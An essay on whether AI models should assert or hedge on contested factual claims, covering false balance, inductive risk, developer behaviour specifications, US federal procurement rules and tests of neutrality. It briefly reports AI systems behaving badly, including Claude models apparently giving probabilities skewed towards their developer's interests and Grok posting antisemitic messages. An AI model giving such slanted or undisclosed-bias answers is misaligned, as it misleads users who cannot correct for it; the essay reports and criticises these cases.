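# Should AI models take sides on contested factual claims?

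## Factual questions, value questions and questions that mix them

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, including divisive ones such as where COVID-19 came from, how far humans are changing the climate, who won an election, and what "sex" and "gender" mean. Some people want a model to state plainly where the evidence points, while others want it to stay out of the argument. Most of the ideas in this dispute come from older debates in philosophy, journalism and teaching.

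Two users who ask "Is nuclear power safe?" may expect different answers. One has read that coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do, and expects a yes. The other lives near the site of a planned reactor, remembers Chernobyl, and expects the model to take the danger seriously. If the model answers yes, the second user will think it has sided with the industry, and if it answers no, the first will think it has sided with the protesters. Hedging doesn't avoid the problem, because "there are arguments on both sides" is sometimes a concession to people who deny the safety record, and it sounds like one to someone who thinks the record is excellent.

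The question is hard partly because it combines different kinds of claim. An *empirical claim* is about how the world is, and evidence can support or undermine it, such as "coal plants kill more people per unit of electricity than nuclear plants do". A *value judgement* is about what is good, right or worthwhile, and evidence alone cannot settle it, such as "a small chance of a disaster is worse than a steady number of deaths from smoke". Answering a *mixed question* requires both kinds of claim, or requires someone to choose a definition first. "Is nuclear power safe?" is mixed because answering it requires knowing roughly how many people reactors kill and having some view of how many deaths are too many.

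### Who is disagreeing?

A question is *publicly contested* when the public or politicians disagree about it, whether or not the relevant experts do. Most of the disagreement over AI answers comes from treating public dispute as evidence that experts disagree.

Teachers have faced this problem for decades. The philosopher of education Michael Hand distinguishes between teaching a question directively, by guiding pupils towards an answer, and teaching it nondirectively, by laying out the possible answers impartially. Hand's rule, as EdUHK's *Seminar* (2025) summarises it, is to teach nondirectively only where reasonable people could hold opposing views. Disagreement alone is not enough. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a study guide to Hand's work, gives the example of the shape of the world, since some people deny that it is round but no school treats the question as open.

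Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy take the opposing view, which Hand's talk examines. They think teachers should stay nondirective on any question under active political dispute, whether on ballots, in courts or in party platforms, even if the evidence decisively favors one side. The rule has some appeal for AI, since one company's model answers many people and its mistakes can reach all of them. But the rule would let a party turn any fact into an open question by denying it in a manifesto.

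### Five kinds of answer

Suppose a user asks only the empirical part of the question, whether nuclear plants cause fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal plants. A model can respond in roughly five ways.

| Kind of answer | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | "Yes, far fewer." | The answer, with a signal that little doubt remains |
| State a probability | "Almost certainly, about 99%." | The answer and the amount of doubt |
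| Attribute | "Researchers who compared death rates say so." | Who holds the view, but not whether they are right |
| List views without a verdict | "Some say yes, others say no." | That people disagree, but not who has the better evidence |
| Decline | "I don't take positions on that." | Nothing about power plants, though perhaps that the topic is touchy |

To *hedge* is to weaken or withhold a statement, either by adding doubt or by listing views without a verdict. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word to mean expressing uncertainty, while others use it to mean citing an opposing view to stay neutral. These two kinds of hedging deserve different treatment. A *calibrated* model expresses as much confidence as the evidence warrants. If the evidence supports 70% confidence, "about 70% likely" is the most informative thing a model can write. Expressing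 doubt is a fault only when the model expresses more than the evidence justifies.

### False balance and false certainty

A model can be miscalibrated in two ways. It shows *false balance* when it presents two positions as equally supported although the evidence strongly favours one, and *false certainty* when it presents a question as settled although the evidence is inconclusive. A model that gave Chernobyl's death toll as 433 without qualification would show false certainty, because published estimates run as high as 60,000.

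The worry about false balance comes largely from newspapers. American reporters learn to give both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention, and Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how that habit affected coverage of climate change. They drew a random sample of 636 news stories from the 3,543 that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* ran on global warming between 1988 and 2002, excluding editorials and letters. Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Boykoff and Boykoff recorded how each of these treated the question, using the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their standard for what scientists agreed on.

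In 52.65% of those stories, the human contribution and purely natural causes got roughly equal attention. Another 35.29% mentioned both sides but stressed the human contribution, which the researchers thought was closest to the science. Only 6.18% stressed the doubts, and 5.88% presented the human contribution alone. So most of the distortion came from reporters following a norm of fairness, and very little came from stories that openly favoured the sceptics.

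Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how stories treated *action* on warming. They found that 78.20% balanced voluntary and cautious measures against mandatory and urgent ones, and they counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for mandatory action. A blog post, Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), accepted the finding about the science but objected that the paper had confused scientific findings with what ought to be done. The objection is correct. How much a country should pay to limit warming depends partly on values, so a reporter who gives space to several policies may be doing the job well. The 78.20% is therefore mostly not evidence of false balance, though the 52.65% is.

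The study is also old. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, repeated the exercise for 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately and 150, under 6%, showed false balance. They included letters and editorials and used a different set of newspapers, so the 53% and 6% figures are not directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests false balance has become much less common.

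AI models need not share newspapers' habit of false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a test of three models with downloadable weights, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, in which users voiced scepticism about science. None of the three shifted to false balance. Llama's use of language asserting the consensus roughly tripled, Qwen's rose by less while its tone softened, and Mistral's barely changed. A user's scepticism is not evidence about the science, so Llama's reaction is hard to call calibrated, even though it went in the opposite direction from false balance.

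### Assert the facts, stay neutral on values?

One simple proposal is that a model should assert empirical claims as firmly as the evidence allows and stay neutral on value judgements. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes false balance as a problem that arises when journalists apply a principle suited to opinions to checkable facts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a scheme for grading the neutrality of AI answers. The scheme has separate standards for factual questions and "should" questions, and it treats false equivalence between strongly and weakly supported claims as a failure.

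Extending neutrality to the facts as well would be worse. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) concludes that an AI that never persuaded anyone of anything political would have to hide the information most likely to change a user's mind.

So the proposal is sound as a default, but it assumes that a model can separate facts from values. Philosophers have challenged that assumption in two ways.

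The first attack on a sharp divide between facts and values concerns words such as "cruel", which Putnam (2004) discusses in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising the teacher, but a historian who calls a king exceptionally cruel may only be describing the reign. Defenders of the divide reply that "cruel" combines a description ("causes deep suffering") with a separate attitude of disapproval. Putnam answers that nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel, while someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be very cruel and cause no obvious pain. To apply the word correctly, a speaker has to understand the evaluation behind it.

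Philosophers call such terms thick concepts. A European research project on the philosophy of risk concluded that "risk" and "safety" are thick concepts, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. If so, a model that answers "Is it safe?" with a yes or no is also making a value judgment.

Even some philosophers who reject the fact-value distinction, such as Millgram in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, doubt this argument against it. A model can also often avoid a thick word. "Safe" may be impossible to separate cleanly into fact and value, but "deaths per unit of electricity" contains much less evaluation and is more useful to the user. Putnam's argument is a stronger objection to the other half of the proposal. He holds that a statement can be warranted or unwarranted without being a description, so blanket neutrality on values needs a defence other than "there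 is no fact of the matter".

### How much evidence is enough?

The second attack concerns the decision to assert anything at all. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

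The philosopher Carl Hempel named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. A little arithmetic makes the dependence on values visible. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of asserting it if it is false, and B the cost of withholding it if it is true. Asserting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and withholding has an expected cost of p × B. Asserting is the better choice when

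p > A / (A + B).

If asserting a false claim is as bad as failing to assert a true one, an AI model can assert any claim that is more than 50% likely to be true. If a false assertion is nine times as bad, the claim must be more than 90% likely. The evidence determines how likely the claim is, but how bad each mistake would be is a value judgement.

For many questions, the model should state the evidence and the probability, and let the user, who knows what is at stake, decide how high a probability is enough. A user deciding whether to evacuate and a user settling a bet can both use an estimate of "about 20% likely", though they will use it differently.

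Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that stating a probability of 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which needs its own threshold of evidence. That argument seems hasty, because a person can offer 0.8 as a best estimate without treating it as established, and an error of a few points rarely changes what anyone does.

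Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take inductive risks, or risks of error, before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and classify data. In animal studies of dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, a strict standard of statistical significance yields fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, and a lax standard does the reverse. Only a better test can reduce both errors. Whoever sets the standard therefore chooses which error to risk more, and a model that repeats "no significant effect" without giving the standard leaves the user unaware of that choice.

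Giving probabilities instead of taking sides has other limits. Models often turn numbers into words, and whether 70% becomes "probably" or "possibly" can matter to the reader. The probabilities may also be skewed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when users mentioned an investment while asking whether the AI bubble would pop, Claude models gave lower probabilities of a pop if the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was in OpenAI. Users cannot correct for a bias that the answer does not disclose. Readers also don't want a probability attached to every sentence, so a model has to state some claims outright.

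None of this justifies hedging on well-supported claims. Under the formula, a model should assert a claim that is 99.99% likely to be true unless asserting it falsely would be about ten thousand times worse than wrongly staying silent. Inductive risk matters mostly when the probability is in the middle of the range or a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Worked example: "Is nuclear power safe?"

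The empirical part has good data. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity for coal and about 0.03 for nuclear, counting air pollution and accidents. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, so a town of that size would have about 25 deaths a year if it ran on coal and one every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power. These figures are still current, as Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026) draws on the same underlying studies.

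The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) also lists much higher Chernobyl estimates, from 4,000 to 60,000, which assume that even very low doses of radiation raise the risk of cancer. Douglas's point applies here, since anyone who especially fears undercounting has a reason to prefer that assumption. But even with 60,000 deaths at Chernobyl, the nuclear rate rises to only about 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a thirtieth of coal's. The coal figure comes from European plants with good pollution controls, and the worldwide rate may be four to nine times higher.

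What remains is the value judgement. Two people can accept every number above and still disagree about whether a rare accident that empties a region is worse than a larger number of scattered deaths from smoke, or about what the present generation may leave behind as waste. An answer that keeps these apart might read:

> Measured by deaths, nuclear power is one of the safest ways to make electricity. It causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the same as wind and solar. Coal causes about 25, and oil and gas also cause far more than nuclear. Researchers disagree about how many people Chernobyl killed, but even an estimate of 60,000 leaves nuclear far below coal. Whether that is safe enough depends on which risks you are willing to accept. Some people mind a small chance of a very large accident more than steady deaths from air pollution, and some worry most about long-lived waste.

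The answer states the death rates as fact, expresses doubt only where the evidence is uncertain, and leaves the user to judge what risk is acceptable. An opponent of nuclear power could still object that it opens with deaths per unit of electricity, a measure on which nuclear does well, rather than with the worst accident on record. That is a fair objection to the emphasis, though it gives no reason to doubt the numbers, and no wording would fully remove it because every answer has to put something first.

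## What developers and the US government tell models to say

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the US government all broadly ask for models that get the facts right and don't push a political line. They differ over who or what decides that a claim is settled. Developers usually set out their position in a *behaviour specification*, a published document on how their models should behave, while the government sets out its position in the terms on which it buys AI.

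### OpenAI and the flat Earth

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec on May 8, 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). One of the draft's default behaviours was "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (Zvi Mowshowitz's review *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists them in full). OpenAI's example was a user who believes that the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, the model mentioned that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere and offered to talk about it. When the user insisted, the model was supposed to say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it wasn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI marked as wrong a reply that repeated that the Earth is not flat and urged the user to look at the evidence.

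This approach has some merit, because the user hadn't asked a question and lecturing people who have already heard the evidence is tiresome. But neither approved reply asserts that the Earth is round. The first only attributes the claim to scientists, and the second drops it, although the user has added only insistence. A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of the review wanted models to separate the empirical claims in a dispute from the value judgements, which the reader considered better than presenting "both sides".

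*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of the second version of its Model Spec, lists a new group of principles called "Seek the truth together". The October 2025 version uses "Is the Earth flat?" as its standard example of a question with a factual answer, and under it the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. A separate rule covers sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. It requires that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question, so the model should give the same facts again to a user who insists that the Earth is flat.

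Part of the old default remains. The model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it but should not "try to persuade the user". That seems about right to me for a stranger's unprompted opinion, though explaining is hard to distinguish from persuading.

 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

### What the Model Spec leaves open

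OpenAI's rule "Assume an objective point of view", which sorts questions by type, is close to the simple proposal that models assert facts and stay neutral on values. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should lay out laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. The company makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

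On topics where people hold several views, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. If 40% of the public believes a claim that almost no evidence supports, the claim deserves a large part of the answer by the first standard but only a sentence by the second. OpenAI doesn't specify which standard takes priority or whose acceptance counts, though its emphasis on science and reliable sources suggests that evidence should take priority on factual questions.

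The worked examples don't help much, because most concern values or tastes: whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder, whether to believe in affirmative action, whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. The example on taxing the wealthy is more revealing because it also involves a factual question. Whether to raise the tax is partly a value judgement, but its effect on investment is an empirical matter that economists study. The approved answer says that opponents think higher taxes could discourage investment and slow growth, and ends by noting that the decision involves balancing several goals. It doesn't say how large the effect on investment is or how good the evidence for it is, so a reader could conclude that the economics is as much a matter of taste as the fairness of the tax.

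OpenAI is firmer about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and adds that China censors discussion of them. One rejected answer changes the subject, and another describes the square as a historic site without mentioning the massacre. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising event is itself an agenda because it favours the status quo. So, at least in this case, OpenAI treats a fact as settled even though a government denies it.

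OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one. As with inductive risk, that value judgement is needed to decide how confident a model should be before it answers without hedging. OpenAI does ask for more caution when a mistake could have serious consequences for the user. It also tells models to avoid expressing uncertainty as a percentage unless asked, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", which read more naturally but are less precise.

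OpenAI also lets businesses that build apps on its models override the default. A business can instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI approves of an answer that does so outright, though it acknowledges that the app's users may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI forbids outside customisation that would bias answers enough to undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

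### Anthropic and xAI: distrust of official sources

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains three instructions relevant to disputed facts. Claude should represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. It should be calibrated, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. It should also avoid "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to stay out of controversy.

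Relying on official bodies and calibrating to the evidence lead to the same answer on most questions, but not when an official body is more confident than the evidence allows. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. A model that relied on official bodies would have repeated this, while a calibrated model would correctly have expressed some doubt because the evidence was thin.

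They also conflict when politicians dispute something that researchers don't. If "empirical consensus" means agreement among the public, Claude should offer several perspectives on any fact that enough people deny, which would often be the vagueness that Anthropic calls cowardice. The conflict mostly disappears if the phrase means agreement among the people best placed to judge, and this reading fits the rest of the constitution much better.

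The drawback of Anthropic's approach is that the model has to judge the evidence itself. It may wrongly conclude that it has weighed the evidence better than official bodies have, as cranks do. Official bodies at least publish their reasons and can be challenged by name. Letting a model depart from their views is therefore only as reliable as the model's judgement, which users can hardly check unless the model shows the evidence.

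xAI, the developer of Grok, went further in the instructions it published in 2025. In July of that year they told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". That second condition is a sound one, since it makes evidence the test. But singling out politically incorrect claims for encouragement tilts the model before it has looked at any evidence. xAI deleted the line the same month, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

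### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers large language models that federal agencies buy and does not regulate the private market. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles.

"Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids a model to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can make them readily visible by disclosing documents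 such as its specification, its evaluations or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins).

The case for the order begins with two real failures. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Another model's answer was that nobody should misgender a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error, and any customer may refuse to pay for a product that makes it. OpenAI evidently considers the second an error too, because its Model Spec approves the one-word answer "Yes" to almost the same question, whether misgendering someone would be acceptable to prevent such a disaster. The order's definition of truth-seeking also describes calibration fairly well. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes Arrieta, a former chief information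 officer of the health department, who saw the resulting guidance as a demand for truth and accountability, not a ban on any model.

The order gives some grounds for critics' worry that officials will end up defining truth. It counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, but whether employers unconsciously favour some applicants is at least partly an empirical question. A model that reported evidence of such a bias would follow the order's truth-seeking principle but might appear to violate its other principle. A defender can reply that the order forbids only *manipulating* answers, so an accurate report is safe. That is the better reading, but vendors can't be sure officials will adopt it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying he aimed to keep "woke Marxist lunacy" out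 of the models, which won't reassure vendors who expect officials to be even-handed.

The White House budget office (OMB) softened the order when it told agencies how to apply it. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may ask for more, including the results of bias tests. OMB doesn't specify who judges whether a model's answers are true, so each agency has to decide, largely from the vendor's own documents. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

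The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, proposed a much stronger check. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government test a model's "truthfulness" at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to disclose the questions or the method. A vendor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would owe reasonable decommissioning costs. The draft also dropped the order's exception for judgements that users prompt or can see, so disclosing a judgement to users would no longer have protected a vendor.

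Suppose the answer key for such a benchmark marked as true a claim that most researchers doubt. If the vendor learned that its model had failed but not on which question, the easiest remedy would be to train the model towards whatever officials seemed to want, even if nobody had ordered a falsehood. After GSA revised the draft, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other civil liberties organisations made a similar objection, arguing that undefined terms combined with government benchmarks invite political misuse. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies also complained about the revision, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed parts, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

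According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), GSA issued its final clause in early October 2026, effective October 19, with some of the changes industry groups had requested. Later that month, the Pentagon gave its buyers guidance supporting the two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Hickok thinks the government checks models too little, and EPIC fears that it will have too much discretion in how it checks them. Both can be right, because the government learns little from vendors' paperwork alone, and testing models against a secret answer key would give it too much power. Publishing the benchmarks would address much of EPIC's complaint, but vendors would then train their models to pass. The government could instead keep the current questions secret and publish the method, the sources behind the answer key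 and retired questions.

### Tests of neutrality

Developers have their own tests, most of which measure something other than accuracy. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as a case for the Democratic approach to healthcare and a case for the Republican one. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

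Testing for bias with paired prompts works well on policy questions, where a model that writes a good essay for one party and a grudging one for the other is plainly biased. It works badly on factual questions. If one prompt asks for the evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other asks for the evidence that they don't, honest answers will be lopsided. A model that supported both claims equally strongly would score higher, but it would be showing false balance. OMB suggests prompt pairs on politically oriented topics as one example of a bias test, so an agency that relied on them could reward false balance, which the truth-seeking principle forbids.

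*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality by whether people on both sides approve of an answer. This definition has the same weakness, because a side that rejects a well-supported claim may disapprove of any answer that asserts it. The measure is more useful for choosing between wordings. If two answers assert the same claim with equal confidence but one annoys far fewer people, the model should use that one.

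OpenAI runs a narrower test, which checks whether its models obey the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the Spec as a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. The test can detect when a model calls the shape of the Earth a matter of opinion, but it can't settle cases that the Spec leaves open, such as a popular claim with little evidence.

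A test could instead deduct marks whenever a model avoids a verdict. That would catch false balance on settled questions, but it would also penalize expressing doubt on open ones, which would push models towards false certainty. Scoring the probabilities a model states avoids this problem. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. A model that gives 50% to a true claim scores 0.25, and one that gives it 99% scores 0.0001. A model that gives 99% to a false claim scores about 0.98. Over many questions, both false balance and false certainty make the score worse.

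The questions people argue about most don't have known answers, though, so the Brier score can't be used on them. Whoever writes a test with those questions has to decide what the evidence shows before grading the answers.

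## When expert agreement settles a question

A model that asserts what the evidence supports has to judge when the evidence is good enough. On most subjects, the quickest way to judge is to check whether the experts agree. Philosophers have worked out a good deal about when to trust expert agreement, mostly with ordinary people in mind.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Checking their claims directly won't work, because many of the claims are esoteric, which for Goldman means that the layperson can't tell whether they are true. That leaves five kinds of evidence:

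- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified judges think of them, which includes their degrees and other credentials
- signs that one of them has an interest or a bias
- their track records

An expert's bias is often the easiest thing to check. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Track records are useful because claims that only experts can judge now can become easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that date anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens.

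*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably use clues such as experts' arguments to reach a better-justified judgement. Arguments can certainly mislead. Goldman suggests that an expert who rebuts every point while the opponent rebuts none probably knows more, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect good coaching. Models reply quickly and smoothly about everything, so a user can't learn much from their manner. A model judging human experts has a better chance than a layperson, since it has read much of the technical literature and can follow many of the arguments.

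### Why a head count isn't enough

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If five experts judge independently and all endorse the claim, their endorsements each triple the odds, bringing them to 243 to 1, or 99.6%. But if four of the five copy the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because those four would have agreed with the first whether the claim was true or false.

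Goldman's example of copying is a guru with devoted followers, but a colleague who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, whether or not the expert is right, also adds no evidence. The colleague's agreement counts only if it is more likely when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. Suppose four colleagues separately check the first expert's work, and each endorses it 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, so four endorsements raise them from 3 to 1 to about 15 to 1, or 94%. Copying would have left the odds at 3 to 1, while five independent judgements would have raised them much further.

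A majority can therefore be on the weaker side. If ten experts endorse a claim but nine of them copied the tenth, and two others independently reject it, the odds in favor of the claim are 3 to 9, so it is probably false. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more heavily on a few leaders than evolutionary biologists do, and he uses the same reasoning to explain why creationists wouldn't deserve more trust even if there were more of them.

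A model can sometimes detect copying that a layperson would miss, such as when ten review articles all rest on the same trial. It can also mistake copies for independent agreement on a huge scale, since a claim that appears on a thousand web pages may have come from one press release.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

Experts who never copy each other can still share a mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the actual cause was bacteria. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* traces the error to several unrelated causes. A prominent researcher seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies had little interest in a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry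 Marshall, who favoured the bacterial theory, infected himself with the bacteria and then took antibiotics to try to change his colleagues' minds.

Miller proposes trusting a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and offers three conditions for judging this, each a matter of degree. *Social calibration* requires the experts to share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are really agreeing about the same thing. Miller doubts that a 1994 United Nations conference on population met this condition, because its agreement apparently left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings. *Apparent consilience of evidence* requires several kinds of evidence to point the same way, with nobody ignoring or suppressing contrary findings. *Social diversity* requires the experts to come from varied backgrounds. Miller imagines epidemiologists and chemists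 agreeing that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, then supposes that tobacco companies paid for all of the studies. Nobody should then trust the consensus, even though the evidence would look just as varied as before.

Miller also criticises Goldman for demanding independence, arguing that scientists who debate each other and divide up the work often do better than those who work alone. That seems a little unfair, since Goldman does give credit to an expert who hears a colleague's reasons and tests them. Miller's better point is that independent people may all use the same method. Five laboratories that work separately can all make the same mistake if they use the same faulty test.

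Sometimes experts fake a consensus. In a 1956 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about how much atomic radiation was safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. So a model shouldn't treat an official consensus statement as a substitute for the research behind it, which may be less unanimous.

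None of the conditions requires unanimity, because a model that hedged whenever any expert disagreed would hedge on nearly everything. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. A few experts normally dissent even when the evidence is excellent. For example, a handful of scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS.

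The diversity condition is the easiest to abuse, because the members of any group have something in common. Someone who dislikes a finding can always object that the researchers all depend on public grants or all went to university. The objection is reasonable when the shared trait would push them towards that finding, as tobacco money would in research on smoking. Miller wants diversity even where nobody suspects a bias, to guard against unnoticed influences. That is a good reason to recruit researchers more widely, but it does little to help a model decide how much to lower its confidence.

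### What schools should leave open

Hand's rule for teachers is that a question is open only if reasonable people could hold opposing views on it. This rule is called the *epistemic criterion* and goes back to the philosopher Robert Dearden. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) discusses it alongside two competing criteria. Under the *behavioural criterion*, a question is open if people actually disagree about it. Under the *political criterion*, which applies to moral questions, a teacher should endorse an answer only if it follows from the public values of a liberal democracy.

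A model would give quite different answers depending on which of these it followed.

| Question | Behavioural | Political | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth round? | Open, because some people deny it | No verdict, because public values don't settle facts | Settled |
| How many species of beetle are there? | Settled by default, because hardly anyone argues about it | No verdict | Open |
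| May a shop turn customers away because of their race? | Open, if anyone defends it | Settled | Settled, if there is no reasonable case for it |
| Should the voting age be lower? | Open | Open | Open |

The beetle example shows that the behavioural criterion would cause false certainty as well as false balance. Hand points out that many questions are open but too remote from people's concerns for anyone to argue about.

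One drawback of the political criterion is that public values change. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which teachers following this criterion would once have had to condemn and would now have to accept. Journell, who trains teachers, gives a harsher example in the education magazine Kappan. When President Roosevelt ordered the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, most Americans agreed and the Supreme Court upheld the order. A model that took its values from society would have endorsed the camps. Defenders of the political criterion can reply that the camps violated liberal values even though most people supported them. But someone would have had to show that by argument, which the epistemic criterion already requires.

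Teachers aren't always comfortable applying the epistemic criterion. Journell finds that they readily call the shape of the Earth settled but waver over the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, because many pupils and parents believe it. In 2016, about 30% of Americans still thought he was born in Kenya. AI developers face a similar temptation, since they are most likely to lose customers by correcting false beliefs that are popular. A false claim's popularity isn't a reason to present it as open, though it may be a reason to explain the evidence more patiently.

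Journell also accepts that a science teacher may treat climate change as settled while a civics teacher treats it as open. These positions are usually compatible because the teachers are asking different questions. Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau (2026) note in *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy* that there is scientific consensus on the causes but dispute about how to respond. A model can state the causes as fact and leave open what to do about climate change in the same answer.

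The epistemic criterion is easy to apply too broadly, however. Journell would treat laws on which bathrooms transgender people may use as settled, because no data show the public safety risk that the laws' supporters cite. But whether to have such laws is a mixed question, which also depends on values such as privacy and inclusion.

Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Anders and Shudak propose a simpler test, which is whether the authoritative experts in the relevant fields can agree. A model can apply this test much more easily, and on empirical questions it will nearly always give the same result as asking which views are reasonable. It fails when the experts agree for bad reasons, as they did about ulcers, and it is hard to use on moral questions, where people who disagree about the answer tend to disagree about who the experts are. A model should therefore treat expert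 agreement as strong evidence that an empirical question is settled, but still check why the experts agree.

Critics of Hand have also questioned whether a teacher must either endorse a view or stay neutral. Warnick and Smith defend a "soft-directive" approach in between. Tillson's *When to teach for belief* (2017) distinguishes teaching a claim as true from disclosing a belief in it. A teacher who tells a class "Jesus is the son of God" is asking pupils to accept it, while one who says "I believe that Jesus is the son of God" recommends it more weakly. Models can also state a probability.

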